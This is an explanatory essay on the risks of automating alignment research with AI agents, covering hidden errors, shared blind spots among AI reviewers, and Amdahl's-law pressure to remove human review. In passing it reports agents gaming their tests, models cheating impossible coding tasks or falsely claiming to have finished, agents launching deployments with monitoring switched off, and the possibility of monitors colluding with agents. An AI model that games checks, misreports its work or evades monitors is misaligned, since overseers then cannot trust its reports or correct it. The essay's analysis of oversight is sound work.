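Bowkis and colleagues argue that science usually recovers from bad judgement through later work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment research may not get the same chance, because a company that wrongly concludes that a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

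Vizier could not tamper with the test used to score it, but agents often can, and several have gamed their checks. People can restore some of the separation between system and test, but only against tricks they anticipate. The weak-to-strong researchers did not foresee the tricks their agents used. The problem predates agents, since AutoML-Zero had already produced a program that gamed its score.

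### How strong the case for a break is

Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents could produce honest-looking research with mistakes nobody notices, even if the agents are not secretly working against their developers. They give several reasons why AI systems' mistakes could be harder to notice than people's.

Agents can make errors that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the experiment tests for. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

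Combining results creates another problem. If ten papers each find that a new model is safe, together they look almost conclusive. But if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions, and it is hard to tell from the papers how much their assumptions overlap.

Some evidence supports the concern about errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of its attempts. But developers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument is mostly a prediction about harder research, and they have not measured whether reviewers miss more errors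 in AI-written papers than in papers by people. They propose experiments that could test parts of this argument, such as having one team hide errors in a set of papers and another try to find them with AI help.

Companies could also train agents to do fuzzy tasks well, for example by training them on similar tasks that people can check and hoping the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues cite Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) on the need to understand this carry-over well enough to predict it. Otherwise, developers can't tell whether the training worked, because they can't reliably score the fuzzy tasks.

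### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, don't get bored, and react quickly. When an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot in September 2026, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

Anthropic's automated code reviewer also found bugs that skilled engineers had missed, so people have blind spots that AI reviewers can cover.

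The difficulty is that AI reviewers may share blind spots with one another and with the agents they check. Suppose a company uses three AI reviewers, each of which misses 30% of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

Now suppose 20% of errors are of a kind that none of the three can recognise because of how they were all trained. Each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest, so each still misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But all three together now miss

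0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never bring the share of missed errors below 20%. Adding a person who misses half of all errors, independently of those reviewers, would cut it to about 10%.

A company could plant errors to estimate how often its reviewers miss the same ones. It could also use models from different developers, though these may have learned from much of the same text. Human reviewers share biases too, so replacing an AI reviewer with a second person doesn't guarantee independence.

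Pistillo and colleagues say monitors could also collude with the agents they watch. They note that some OpenAI agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off, in which case the monitor's quality makes no difference.

Researchers have proposed ways for AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can check. This would let people supervise a lot of work by making a few small judgements. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of those judgements will still be fuzzy, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. They also think that existing methods don't properly handle pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions. Debate could still help if each small question is easier to judge than the original one,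 but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

### Amdahl's law and human review

Even if people's checks are worth having, companies have a growing incentive to remove them. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, explains why. If people do a share h of the original work at their old speed and agents do the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ k].

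If people do 10% of the work and agents do the other 90% nine times faster, the whole process runs five times as fast. It can never run more than ten times as fast, however fast the agents become, because the human part still takes a tenth of the original time.

| Share of the work that people keep | Speed-up if agents are 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
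| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| None | 100 | No limit from human work |

With agents 100 times faster than people, cutting the human share from 50% to 45% speeds up the process by about 11%, while cutting it from 10% to 5% speeds it up by 83%. A company therefore gains more from automating each further step as fewer human steps remain. Pistillo and colleagues add that AI companies expect an early lead in automated research to last, which makes waiting look even worse.

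Anthropic has already found that human code review slows its work, and that its staff have more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe human attention as the bottleneck for the agents' output. By August, agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week, though much of that text is intermediate work that nobody needs to read.

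### What the idle time means

Wilmers and colleagues found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. This figure also depends on how many sessions each person opens, so it doesn't by itself show that people are wasting four fifths of what the agents could do.

Suppose an engineer runs ten sessions, and each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs six minutes of her attention. She takes an hour to get round all ten, so each session spends 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of its time, waiting for her or getting her attention. If she ran only three sessions, each agent would finish its 12 minutes just as she finished with the other two, and that share would fall to a third. She would still answer ten requests an hour, so the seven extra sessions add idle time but no output.

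Faster agents wouldn't help her either. If they took six minutes instead of 12, she would still answer ten requests an hour, and her ten sessions would be idle 90% of the time. She could double her output by spending three minutes on each request instead of six, so she has an incentive to look less carefully. That would widen the oversight gap if each request still needs six minutes of her time.

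She could also use her attention better. One engineer at Anthropic complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone. Some staff now have an agent sort the requests from other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents in ways like this rose from 10% to 22%. Here again, people supervise at a higher level, and an AI system decides which problems they see first.

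Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm compared with a bad decision, so a high idle share is not in itself a reason to remove the person.

### Whether people are the real limit

Amdahl's law applies to any step that stays slow, and in AI research that step may be computation, such as training runs. A project might have four days of training runs, five days of coding and analysis, and one day of human decisions. If agents do the coding and analysis 100 times faster, the project takes 5.05 days instead of ten, and removing the human day would make it only 25% faster. If the four days of training had also been coding, removing the human day would make the project about 12 times faster.

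The incentive to cut out people is much weaker if computing is scarce. Pistillo and colleagues cite the AI researcher Noam Brown, who thinks a lab with the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing would probably make less progress than labs do today. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, but it has not published its analysis.

The limit could also be good judgement. Anthropic repeated its test, in which models choose the next step in a project, on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. Claude models suggested something better only about 20% of the time, far less often than when the researcher had gone off course. If people still make many decisions better than the models, removing people would save time but lead to more failed projects. The calculation from Amdahl's law doesn't include this loss because it counts only the time a human step takes.

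Anthropic doubts that research judgement will protect the human role for long. It argues that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which Claude is already good at making, and that models may eventually acquire research judgement too. The speed tests support the first point well, but the second is a guess based on how other skills developed.

### Keeping a slow step on purpose

A company can also keep a human step and accept the delay, as OpenAI did when it paused training twice in 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown, although the company had just described how much faster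 its research was going.

Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but expects that this would mainly change which company is ahead. It has told investors that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, without saying which ones. One of its employees described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

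The total time a slow step takes depends on how often it occurs. If a company stops all other work for a one-day review before each of four releases a year, it loses about 1% of the year. Reviewing 200 agent experiments a day for an hour each would take 25 people working full time. Thorough review of a few major decisions therefore takes little time for now, but if agents made releases ten times as frequent, the same one-day reviews would take up 11% of the year.
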